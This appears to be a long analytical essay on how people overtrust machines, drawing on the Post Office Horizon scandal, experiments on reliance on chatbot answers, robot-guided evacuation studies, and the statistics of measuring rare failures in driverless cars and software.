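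The law was once stricter about computer evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended abolishing this requirement. It accepted the argument that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or result from data entry mistakes. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000, and the courts returned to an older presumption that machines are in working order.

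The Law Commission's argument left out the possibility that Horizon could take correct entries and produce a wrong but plausible balance. Nobody at the branch could detect such an error just by looking at the screen.

When the Post Office produced a Horizon record showing a shortfall in a prosecution, the court presumed that the record was reliable. The defendant had to point to some evidence that it wasn't before the prosecution had to prove that Horizon worked. In principle, the prosecution still had to prove theft or false accounting beyond reasonable doubt, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records with the best evidence of faults, and defendants who didn't know what had gone wrong could hardly say which records they needed. Before her trial in 2010, the postmaster Seema Misra argued that the Post Office had disclosed too little about Horizon. The judge let the trial go ahead,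 the jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

Even a very reliable system can produce false accusations at this scale. Suppose 10,000 branches open 300 days a year, and the software creates a false shortfall on one branch-day in 100,000. It is right 99.999% of the time but still creates 30 false shortfalls a year. If theft by postmasters causes another 20 a year, and there are no other causes, only 40% of shortfalls are thefts. A jury that assumes the software can't be wrong will think all of them are. These figures are invented, but they show why general reliability is weak evidence in a case that reaches court. The prosecution selects the days on which something went wrong, and the software's performance on other days is little help in judging what happened on those.

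How far the scandal counts as overtrust depends on whose belief we consider. Jurors who knew nothing about the bugs clearly underestimated the chance of a software error. Many postmasters recall the Post Office's helpline staff telling them that nobody else had such problems, which made it hard for them to find out about the bugs. But the public inquiry concluded in 2025 that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the early version of Horizon could produce false data. Anyone who knew this and still told a court that the system was sound was misleading the court, which is a different problem from overtrust.

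In *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021), the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues propose that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known faults and how its owner manages them. This would give defendants specific information they could use to challenge the evidence. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption that computers work correctly. Requiring proof that every device is reliable could slow routine cases such as drink-driving, so the ministry proposed that the change should not cover evidence that a device merely records, including breathalyser readings.

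### How an answer sounds

Horizon displayed false balances the same way it displayed true ones. AI assistants could signal doubt in their wording, but users often can't tell from the wording whether an answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this by showing 301 participants answers and explanations from three language models and asking how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, so the answers were wrong between 37% and 50% of the time.

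A model assigns probabilities to possible answers, which users don't normally see. Steyvers and colleagues compared these hidden probabilities with people's estimates in two ways. The first is calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

To measure calibration error, the researchers group estimates of similar confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. If people give answers a 90% chance of being right and 60% are right, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points. People's calibration error was much larger than the models'. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by being overconfident.

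The second measure is discrimination, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' hidden probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Someone can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a user who gives every answer a 55% chance of being right, when 55% are right, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers to check.

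Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Expressions of doubt such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses whose wording matched the model's hidden confidence, both gaps narrowed. They simulated this using answers they had already collected, and participants chose no more correct answers than before. Newer models may also express doubt differently. Still, the results suggest that these users had no fixed belief that the AI was always right, and instead judged it by the length and wording of its answers, which were a poor guide to its errors.

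A friendly manner can have a similar effect. Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* describes a Penn State experiment in which 477 people used an AI assistant designed to give false information. According to Digital Trends, it posed as a health assistant and claimed, among other things, that ginger could outperform chemotherapy against cancer. People given a version that made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies gradually trusted it more than those given a flat, impersonal one.

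Liao and Sundar attribute the difference to what they call the negative machine heuristic, a common assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments. The chatty version made people less likely to think this way. So people hold at least two stereotypes about machines, that they are precise and that they are rigid. A conversational assistant can weaken the second stereotype, which might have kept people cautious.

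The experiment also tested ways of prompting people to verify the claims. According to Digital Trends, seeing a verification button had almost no effect, but using it made the information seem less credible. Exactly half of the people given a choice checked. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, which is presumably why one version of the experiment forced participants to do so. Since the assistant gave misinformation in every version, the experiment can't show whether checking leaves people's trust intact when the assistant is right.

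### Following a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had set to give the correct answer about half the time and to confidently explain the obvious wrong answer the other half.

In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

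| | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and set to be wrong | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident (77% against 65% without it), and their confidence didn't fall significantly even if the chatbot happened to give them more wrong answers. However, averaging the last two rows gives about 51%, so people did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than without one. It was therefore reasonable to consult the chatbot, but a mistake to accept its wrong answers almost as readily as its right ones.

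Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, removed even this benefit by making the advice almost always wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a language model was unlikely to get right, and in all but the first experiment they showed recorded answers from the model Step 3.5 Flash.

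Without money at stake, people with no AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with AI got 9.2% right. Some people must therefore have accepted the AI's wrong answer over a correct one that they had or could have reached. The third experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants in it gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

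| | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

People rated their confidence even on questions they had declined, which may have pulled down the averages without AI, but this can explain only a little of the difference. Even if every declined question in the first column had been rated zero, the average for the rest would be only about 36. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, and the share of questions people declined still fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake.

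These figures don't describe what happens when people use a good assistant. Marcoccia and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the questions, and all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right. Participants who were used to assistants that good had some reason to expect correct answers, and nobody told them during the experiment that the answers they were getting were wrong.

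### Belief or lack of effort

People might accept a wrong answer because they believe the AI, or because checking takes too much effort. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether trust, effort or the fluency of the answers explains their results, but the payments in their third experiment help separate belief from effort.

With 10 cents to win or lose, answering makes money on average only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. At an average confidence of 74, people with AI would have expected to gain about 5 cents per question. At their actual accuracy, they lost more than 6 cents per question, or about 38 cents over the six questions. People without AI lost about 8 cents in total. Answering was sensible given what the people with AI believed, and declining would have taken no effort. Their estimate of the risk was wrong, so this was overtrust.

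Most of the participants probably did not believe the AI was infallible. Someone who puts the chance of an error at zero has no reason to be more careful when the stakes rise, but money did make people more careful. They asked for the AI's advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. The money gave them no new information about the AI, so the change must have come from care or effort. An average of 74 could still include some people who were certain and others who were guessing.

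Shaw and Nave's results also point to both causes. People who scored higher on a scale of trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, which suggests belief plays a part. In the first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times higher for each standard deviation of extra trust. In the third experiment, some people earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% for everyone else. But these people had both a reason to try harder and evidence that the AI makes mistakes, so we can't tell which mattered more.

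In the second experiment, some participants had a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. If people follow wrong answers because they haven't thought enough, they should follow more of them when they have less time to think. Participants followed 72% of the wrong answers under time pressure and 75% without it. This is some evidence that too little thought isn't the whole explanation, though the comparison is complicated by people who ran out of time.

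Ability also affects whether people follow wrong answers. In the first experiment, people with higher scores on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them, perhaps because they could spot the errors. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who rejected the AI's answer were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions, so trusting themselves more would not have helped. A user may understand an assistant's flaws accurately and still follow it because they know less than it does.

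### When people turn against the machine

People can be quick to abandon a machine after seeing it make mistakes, which suggests that they don't generally think machines are infallible. In most of the experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants forecast how well business students would do, and chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, often their own. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore make errors, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

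Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported a preference for machines in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one of their experiments, people estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could revise their estimate. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 160 pounds, hears advice of 180 and settles on 170 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People gave identical advice an average weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people, so even those who thought it came from an algorithm moved less than halfway toward it on average. These participants didn't see the algorithm make mistakes, so the result is compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding. People may start out favouring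 an algorithm and abandon it once they see it err, as the perfect automation schema predicts.

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) took 157 people through a simulated session with a university adviser, who sometimes failed to notice that a student had picked an invalid course. In some versions an AI caught the mistake, and every student ended up with a valid schedule. The adviser's mistakes lowered people's trust in the adviser, but catching them didn't raise their trust in the AI.

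This experiment can't show whether people blame humans more than machines. Only the adviser made mistakes, and the AI was right whenever it stepped in, so the results don't show how people would have judged the AI for the same error. Kim and colleagues also inferred who people held responsible from ratings of trust, rather than asking directly. The AI's lack of credit fits the perfect automation schema. If people already expect an AI to catch every mistake, they learn nothing new when it catches one. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest rise in trust.

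Two conditions could reconcile most of these results: whether people find out about the errors, and whether they can accept or reject each answer separately or only the system as a whole.

| Experiment | Did people learn of the errors? | What did they decide on? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Yes | Usually the whole set of forecasts | Many abandoned the model |
| Logg and colleagues | No | Each estimate | They gave an algorithm more weight than people |
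| Marcoccia and colleagues | No | Each answer | Most accepted wrong advice |
| Shaw and Nave, with pay and feedback | Yes | Each answer | They rejected 42% of wrong answers and 8% of right ones |

The people in the last row kept finding out that answers they had accepted were wrong, but they didn't give up on the chatbot. They followed its correct answers slightly more often than people without pay or feedback did, and rejected its wrong answers twice as often. They could do this because people can check the answer to a puzzle by working through it. A forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known, so someone who has seen a model err can't tell which of its next forecasts to reject, and can act on the doubt only by choosing between the model and a person.

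This explanation is a conjecture, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, their payments and the kind of machine. Researchers could test it by showing people the same errors and varying only whether they can judge each output. The staged fire evacuation is harder to explain this way, because people followed a robot after seeing it make a mistake.

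## Measuring overtrust in experiments

To show experimentally that people overtrust a machine, researchers must know both the true risk of relying on it and how risky the participants think it is. Participants also need a real choice, because someone who sees no alternative to following a robot may follow it regardless of how much they trust it.

The film-question experiment in the previous section nearly met these requirements. Marcoccia and colleagues knew how often the AI was wrong, asked people how confident they were, and let them decline to answer. Most experiments on overtrust fail to meet at least one of the requirements.

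Trust questionnaires usually don't measure how risky a system actually is. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, propose treating an average score of 3.61 or more out of 5 on a trust questionnaire as a sign of overtrust. They based the cut-off on surveys of 938 people who watched a short video about facial recognition, used either by the police or for payments. Respondents also described their trust in words, and the overtrust range begins roughly where people said they trusted the system completely. Nobody measured how often the systems failed, so a score of 4 would count as overtrust whether a system misidentified one face in ten or one in a million. Beltrão and colleagues warn that the ranges are only a starting point and depend on context.

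### Following a robot through a maze

In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people looked for the exit of an on-screen maze that resembled an office building. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. In the first round, the robot went straight to the exit, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or led the person to a corner with no exit and stopped. It performed the same way in the second round, but participants didn't know it would.

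In one version, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus in each round by getting out within 30 seconds, after which the bonus shrank, reaching zero at 90 seconds. In the other version, 129 people had to act as if they were in an emergency and would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds. The table shows how many of the people who used the robot in the first round chose it again.

| Version | Chose a good robot again | Chose a failed robot again | Difference |
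|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 83% | 70% | 13 points |
| Emergency | 97% | 50% | 47 points |

After one failure, use of the robot fell by 30% in the bonus version and 50% in the emergency version. But in the bonus version use of the good robot also fell, by 17%, so the failure itself made a difference of only 13 points, which could easily be chance. The contrast between the two versions is therefore larger than the first two figures suggest.

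In both versions, self-reported trust fell by 53% after a failure, so many people in the bonus version kept using a robot they no longer trusted. Of the 42 who chose a failed robot again, 20 did not say they trusted it.

| Reason for choosing a failed robot again (bonus version) | People |
|---|---|
| Curiosity | 15 |
| It did better than they would have done alone | 9 |
| They hadn't realised that it did badly | 6 |
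| They expected it to do better next time | 6 |
| No common reason | 6 |

The clearest signs of overtrust come from the 12 people who missed the failure or expected an improvement. The nine who preferred the robot to going alone may have judged their own sense of direction correctly, though the instructions told them that people typically earned nothing with a bad robot and about 50 cents without a robot. The 15 who were curious may not have misjudged anything.

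Curiosity about the robot also cost participants little. According to the instructions, people with a good robot typically earned the full $1, so using the robot raised the expected bonus only if it was more likely than not to be good. After one failure in one use, Laplace's rule of succession gives a two-thirds chance of another failure. The expected bonus is then 33 cents with the robot and 50 cents without it. Choosing the robot again would cost 17 cents on average, which many people would pay to see what it did next. In the end, participants lost nothing, because the researchers paid everyone the full bonus regardless of their times.

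In the first round, 70% of people chose the robot in the imaginary emergency, compared with 85% in the bonus version. Many of those who declined wrote that they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine. Robinette and colleagues conclude that the kind of risk matters. This is plausible, but the two versions don't isolate the effect of risk because the robot also changed. The one in the emergency version had waving arms and signs that identified it as an evacuation robot.

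The researchers had tried other failures in pilot studies and dropped them because participants couldn't tell that the robot had failed. In one, the robot got stuck against a wall close to the exit. In another, it searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Dropping these failures made sense for the experiment, but it limits the results to failures that people recognise fairly easily. A drop of 50% after an obvious failure is weak evidence of what people do when a failure is hard to see.

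### A building filled with smoke

The same group then ran an experiment in a real building. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot. For some participants, it first entered the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

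While the participants were in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had its lights on and was pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The participants had come in through a different doorway, marked with exit signs.

Wagner and colleagues report that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it. All 13 people who had seen no failure followed it. The researchers had predicted that people who had seen the robot fail would ignore it, as many had in the emergency maze.

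A person who waits beside a robot may be undecided rather than following it. Robinette gave a more detailed count in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), where 37 people followed the robot's directions, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. The total who followed or waited is one lower than in the later paper, which doesn't change the conclusion.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports a main experiment with 26 of the 42 people. Half of the 26 had seen the robot perform poorly, but all of them followed it. The other 16 people took part in small exploratory versions. In one of these, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

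Thirteen people per group is too few to show that the robot's mistakes made no difference. If none of 13 people refuses to follow a faulty robot, the true refusal rate could be as high as 21%. But the experiment rules out a drop as large as the one in the maze. If half of all people refused after a failure, the chance that all 13 would follow would be about one in 8,000.

*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports a later experiment in which researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning and had a robot offer to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% of the 112 participants followed it, which makes it unlikely that the first result was a fluke of one small sample. However, the study mainly compared individuals with groups and one design of robot system with another, so the 95% figure reflects obedience to robots in general, not to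 robots that have just failed.

### Why they might have followed

Most participants reported noticing the robot's earlier mistake, so they may not have thought it was nearly infallible. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech that people seem to believe such robots never make mistakes. But he and his colleagues also consider several other explanations, some of which would mean that the participants did not overtrust the robot.

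Participants may have thought the earlier mistake was irrelevant, since a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room may still find a fire exit, especially if its makers built it for evacuations. That reasoning would be sound if the two tasks depended on separate systems, but a serious error if both relied on the same faulty map. In fact, the robot used no map, because a person was steering it. In the main experiment, there was an exit where the robot pointed, and the smoke was in the hallway that participants had come through, so going the other way may have looked sensible even without a robot.

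Several participants explained the risk away as part of the experiment, and others said that they saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger. The smoke was harmless, so participants who expected almost no harm did not underestimate the risk. The experiment can't show whether they would follow the robot in a real fire.

Others may have deferred to the robot because they were under stress. People often become passive in emergencies and accept any instructions they get, and the researchers suggested to Georgia Tech that the robot had become an authority figure. People in that state may not estimate the risk at all. But this explanation applies only to participants who felt some alarm, and the previous one only to those who felt safe. Participants followed the robot whether or not they said the experiment seemed realistic, so neither explanation can account for everyone.

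Finally, many participants did not notice the exit sign because they were looking almost entirely at the robot. If they saw no other way out, they had no choice to make, and the situation did not meet Wagner and colleagues' conditions for trust. This objection is not fully convincing, because the participants had walked in through the marked doorway a short time earlier and so knew another way out, though they may not have thought of it.

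When the researchers asked participants whether they had trusted the robot, 81% indicated that following it meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that these people inferred their trust from what they had done. A person who has just followed a robot through a smoky building, and can't quite say why, may decide that they must have trusted it, in which case their answer doesn't explain why they followed it. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* similarly warns that in later experiments, people's recorded movements often conflicted with what they said about their own behaviour.

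It is still unclear why people abandoned the robot in the maze but not in the building. Part of the reason may be how the choice was presented. In the maze, people answered an on-screen question about whether they wanted the robot, and they could take their time. In the building, the robot was already pointing in front of them.

A virtual evacuation that Wagner describes suggests that other sources of guidance also affect whether people follow a robot. When a robot offered to lead people all the way to an exit, 75% followed it. That fell to 60% if the robot had made a mistake earlier, to 45% if a crowd was running the other way, and to less than 12% if both were true. The smoke experiment had no crowd, so its participants may have followed a robot they doubted because they had no other guidance.

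### Odd requests and a locked door

Other experiments have tested whether people do what a robot asks when the request is suspicious. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), a home robot asked people to do strange things, such as throw away private letters or pour orange juice into a flower pot. People who had seen the robot make errors rated it less trustworthy, but they were about as likely to do what it asked. Participants were less willing to do things that could not be undone.

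This looks more like politeness or obedience than underestimated risk. The risk that orange juice poses to a plant is obvious. As guests in the experiment, the participants could also reasonably assume that the researchers had approved the requests and would bear any loss. Their greater caution about permanent harm suggests that they did think about consequences.

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) ran their experiment outside the laboratory. They placed a remote-controlled robot at the doors of two Harvard dormitories, where it asked passers-by to let it in or out. Residents needed a card to enter, and signs on the doors told them not to let strangers follow them in. Less than a week before the experiment, students had also received an email warning about thieves. In some trials the robot carried a box of cookies and displayed the name of an invented delivery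 company.

| Robot's request | Helped by people on their own | Helped by groups |
|---|---|---|
| To leave the building | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter, with cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

In 15 of the 72 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and the robot got help in 13 of them. Seven of those 15 trials involved groups, so the figures count trials rather than people. When nobody mentioned a bomb, the robot got help in 29 of 57 trials, or 51%.

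People who said they suspected a bomb helped the robot more often than people who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the interviews may have helped create it. Booth and colleagues asked people who had helped the robot what concerns or hesitations they had, and asked people who had refused why they refused. The question about concerns prompts people to list everything that might have been wrong, including dangers they thought of only after the robot was inside, while someone explaining a refusal can just say that they didn't know what the robot was for. Some people did voice the fear while talking to the robot, but the total combines them with people who mentioned it only in the interview.

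Even people who thought of a bomb when they saw the robot at the door may not have underestimated the risk. They had considered that failure mode but may have judged it extremely unlikely, and their estimate can't be checked because nobody knows how often talking robots outside dormitories carry bombs. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may have expected someone else, such as the security guard, to deal with the danger. One participant admitted letting the robot in only to share the video on Snapchat. One group asked the robot whether it had a card, got no answer and let it in anyway.

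Booth and colleagues count every successful entry by the robot as overtrust. That definition makes sense for a security officer, who cares about who gets through the door, but it assumes a belief about the robot that the experiment would need to measure. They also point out that in 1999, undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. People often let other people through secure doors, so helping a robot may have little to do with beliefs about robots.

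Some evidence suggests that belief played a part. People who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help, with a correlation of 0.38. But they gave these ratings after meeting the robot, so the ratings could be another case of people explaining what they had just done.

### Danger that researchers can't create

Researchers study overtrust in staged emergencies because ethics boards rightly forbid putting people in real danger. A staged emergency that is too convincing may cause panic and hurt someone, but if it isn't convincing enough, the results may not apply to real emergencies. Participants also know that they are in an experiment. At a university they soon tell their friends about the staged emergency, so Wagner advises running such experiments within a few days if possible.

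Staging also removes the true risk that researchers want to compare with people's estimates. In the smoke experiment, the true loss was close to zero for everyone. Researchers could instead measure overtrust by comparing participants' beliefs about the imaginary fire with what is true in the story, but they would then have to decide how often the imaginary robot fails and give participants a fair chance to find out.

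Many experimenters use money instead, because people can lose it without getting hurt. But an ethical experiment usually puts at risk only money the researchers have just offered, and the sums are small. In the maze, about half of the participants named money as their main motive, and the rest named time or fun. When following a bad robot costs 17 cents, someone may follow it even though they have judged the odds correctly. Larger payments would help, but they would still not show how people behave when they might die.

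The samples are narrow. Most volunteers in the smoke experiment were college students, and the average age in the dormitory experiment was 21. The maze players were more varied, but they had all signed up for small paid tasks online and were probably safe at home. These samples are a poor guide to how hospital patients or frightened schoolchildren would treat a robot.

### Scoring reliance

Researchers can learn more from tasks with known answers, where they control how often the machine is wrong. The simplest measure is the share of answers that people accept, but it is a poor one because it lumps together scepticism, verification and reliance, which Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate. One tax filer might doubt an assistant's answer, look up the rule, find that the answer is correct and use it. Another might use the same answer without doubting or checking it. Both relied on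 the assistant, but only the first would have caught an error.

Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, score how people change their minds. People answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again. The researchers calculate two scores:

Relative AI reliance = (switches to right advice) / (cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right)

Relative self-reliance = (refusals of wrong advice) / (cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong)

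Suppose a filer answers 100 yes-or-no tax questions in this way.

| First answers | Questions | Filer ends up with the assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Filer wrong, assistant right | 20 | 17 |
| Filer right, assistant wrong | 10 | 7 |

The filer's final answers match the assistant's on 94 questions, but this overstates the filer's reliance because the two already agreed on 70 of them. Relative AI reliance is 17/20, or 85%, and relative self-reliance is 3/10, or 30%, so the filer usually accepts right advice but often fails to reject wrong advice. These scores leave out the ten questions on which both were wrong from the start, so they don't measure the false reassurance that people get when an AI shares their mistake.

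The filer ends with 80 right answers, up from 70. To judge whether 80 is good, we need to know how many the filer could have got right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

Suppose that 18 of the 30 disagreements concern deductions, where the assistant is right 16 times, and the other 12 concern foreign income, where it is right four times. The best policy is to follow the assistant on deductions and ignore it on foreign income. That gives 60 + 16 + 8 = 84 right answers, four more than the filer got.

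Guo and colleagues' method also separates the filer's four lost answers by cause. The best policy follows the assistant in 18 disagreements, but the filer followed it in 24. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow it 24 times would choose all 18 deductions and six of the foreign-income questions, and would get 82 right on average. The filer therefore lost two answers by following the assistant too often and another two by following it on the wrong questions. A general warning to be more careful might fix the first problem, but to fix the second the filer has to learn which kinds of questions the assistant is bad at.

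These scores don't measure what the filer believed. If each wrong answer costs $30, and the assistant is wrong two times in three when it disagrees with the filer about foreign income, then following it in those cases has an expected loss of $20. A filer who thinks it is wrong only a quarter of the time perceives a risk of $7.50, and so overtrusts it by $12.50. Another filer could know the true error rate but follow the assistant anyway because arguing with software is tiring. That filer would get the same scores without overtrusting the assistant.

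Researchers also have to ask people how likely they think the assistant is to fail. But if people overtrust it because they overlooked a possible failure, asking about that failure brings it to mind and may remove the mistake being measured. One way around this is to ask half of the participants before they choose whether to rely on the assistant, and the other half afterwards. If those asked beforehand rely on it less, the others had probably not been thinking about the failure.

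## Measuring overtrust in everyday use

In a laboratory, researchers know how often a machine fails because they set its error rate. In everyday use, they have to estimate the true risk to show that a person overtrusts a system, and they may know no more than that person about how the system can fail.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a filer overtrusts the tax assistant from the earlier sections. Both people know how often the assistant misses credits and deductions, which account for $10.10 of the expected loss. The other $25 comes from omitted income, a type of error that either of them may have overlooked.

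| Who has thought of omitted income? | Filer's estimate | Evaluator's estimate | Evaluator's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $35.10 | $35.10 | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Only the evaluator | $10.10 | $35.10 | Overtrust | Overtrust |
| Only the filer | $35.10 | $10.10 | Undertrust | Calibrated |
| Neither | $10.10 | $10.10 | Calibrated | Overtrust |

An evaluator who overlooks omitted income reaches the wrong verdict in both cases. If the filer overlooks it too, the filer's estimate matches the evaluator's, and the filer's trust looks calibrated.

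### Counting rare failures

An evaluator could count losses instead of listing failure modes, because a count includes losses from failures that nobody anticipated. But when failures are rare, a reliable count requires a very large amount of use.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. It compares the cars with American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

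| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| what the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that the rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

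The figure of 275 million miles follows from the rule of three. The 8.8 billion figure comes from the margin of error, which for a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. Reducing it to 20% takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. A car that really is 20% safer would have an 80% chance of passing the test after 11 billion miles, but only a 50% chance after 5 billion.

The safer a car is, the more miles it takes to measure its safety. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are more than enough to compare injury crashes, but assessing deaths would take at least 275 million, even if nobody had died.

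*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody judges a car by its mileage alone. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so what matters is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. Suppose engineers think a car causes either one death per 200 million miles or one per 50 million. After 100 million miles without a death, they would be 98% sure of the lower rate if they started out 90% sure of it, but only 82% sure if they started out 50% sure.

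This reasoning is more realistic, but its result depends on the engineers' initial confidence, as the post acknowledges. That confidence has to come from methods such as simulation and design analysis, which are most likely to miss the failures that nobody thought to look for. Kalra and Paddock also recommend such methods, but expect some uncertainty to remain.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found the same problem in software such as flight control programs. If a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, it will run an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. Testing ten copies at once would cut the wait to about 114,000 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten.

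Their calculations show an exception when a program handles only one input a day in normal use and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. The wait for a failure then falls to about 1.3 years. A tax assistant is similar because its maker can run it on thousands of old returns. Measuring its 0.5% rate of omitted income to within 20% would take about 19,000 returns, but someone would have to know the right answer for each one, and the old returns would have to resemble the new ones.

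### One death in 200 million kilometres

Ullrich and colleagues report that after the Williston crash in 2016, Tesla said Autopilot had covered 200 million km before its first death, while human drivers averaged one death per 150 million km. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Autopilot's death rate was 25% lower.

One death is too few to support that conclusion. Let m be the number of deaths that Autopilot would cause on average in 200 million km. If deaths occur independently, the chance of exactly k deaths is

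P(k) = e⁻ᵐ · mᵏ / k!

A 95% interval excludes values of m, the expected number of deaths in 200 million km, that make the actual record too unlikely. At the lower limit, the chance of one or more deaths is 2.5%, so 1 − e⁻ᵐ = 0.025 and m is about 0.025. At the upper limit, the chance of one death or none is 2.5%, so e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) = 0.025 and m is about 5.6. Dividing 200 million km by these values gives a range from one death per 8 billion km to one per 36 million km.

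Autopilot could therefore have been more than 50 times safer than human drivers or four times as dangerous. If it had been twice as dangerous, there would have been a 25% chance of no more than one death in that distance. A second death the next day would have raised the rate to one death per 100 million km, which is worse than the human average.

Tesla also compared Autopilot, which drivers were supposed to use mainly on highways, with a human average that presumably covered every kind of road. The Autopilot figure is for cars with a driver who could take over, so it can't show the risk to someone who trusts the car enough to stop watching.

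With this record, nobody could tell whether a driver who thought Autopilot was slightly safer than a human was overtrusting it. But a driver who thought it could never cause a fatal crash was wrong, as the first one showed. Evaluators can also test specific failures. A failure that is rare over millions of kilometres may be common in certain conditions, as NHTSA's track tests with crossing vehicles showed. Any driver who relied on the car to stop for a crossing truck was overtrusting it, whatever its average death rate.

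### Records that go out of date

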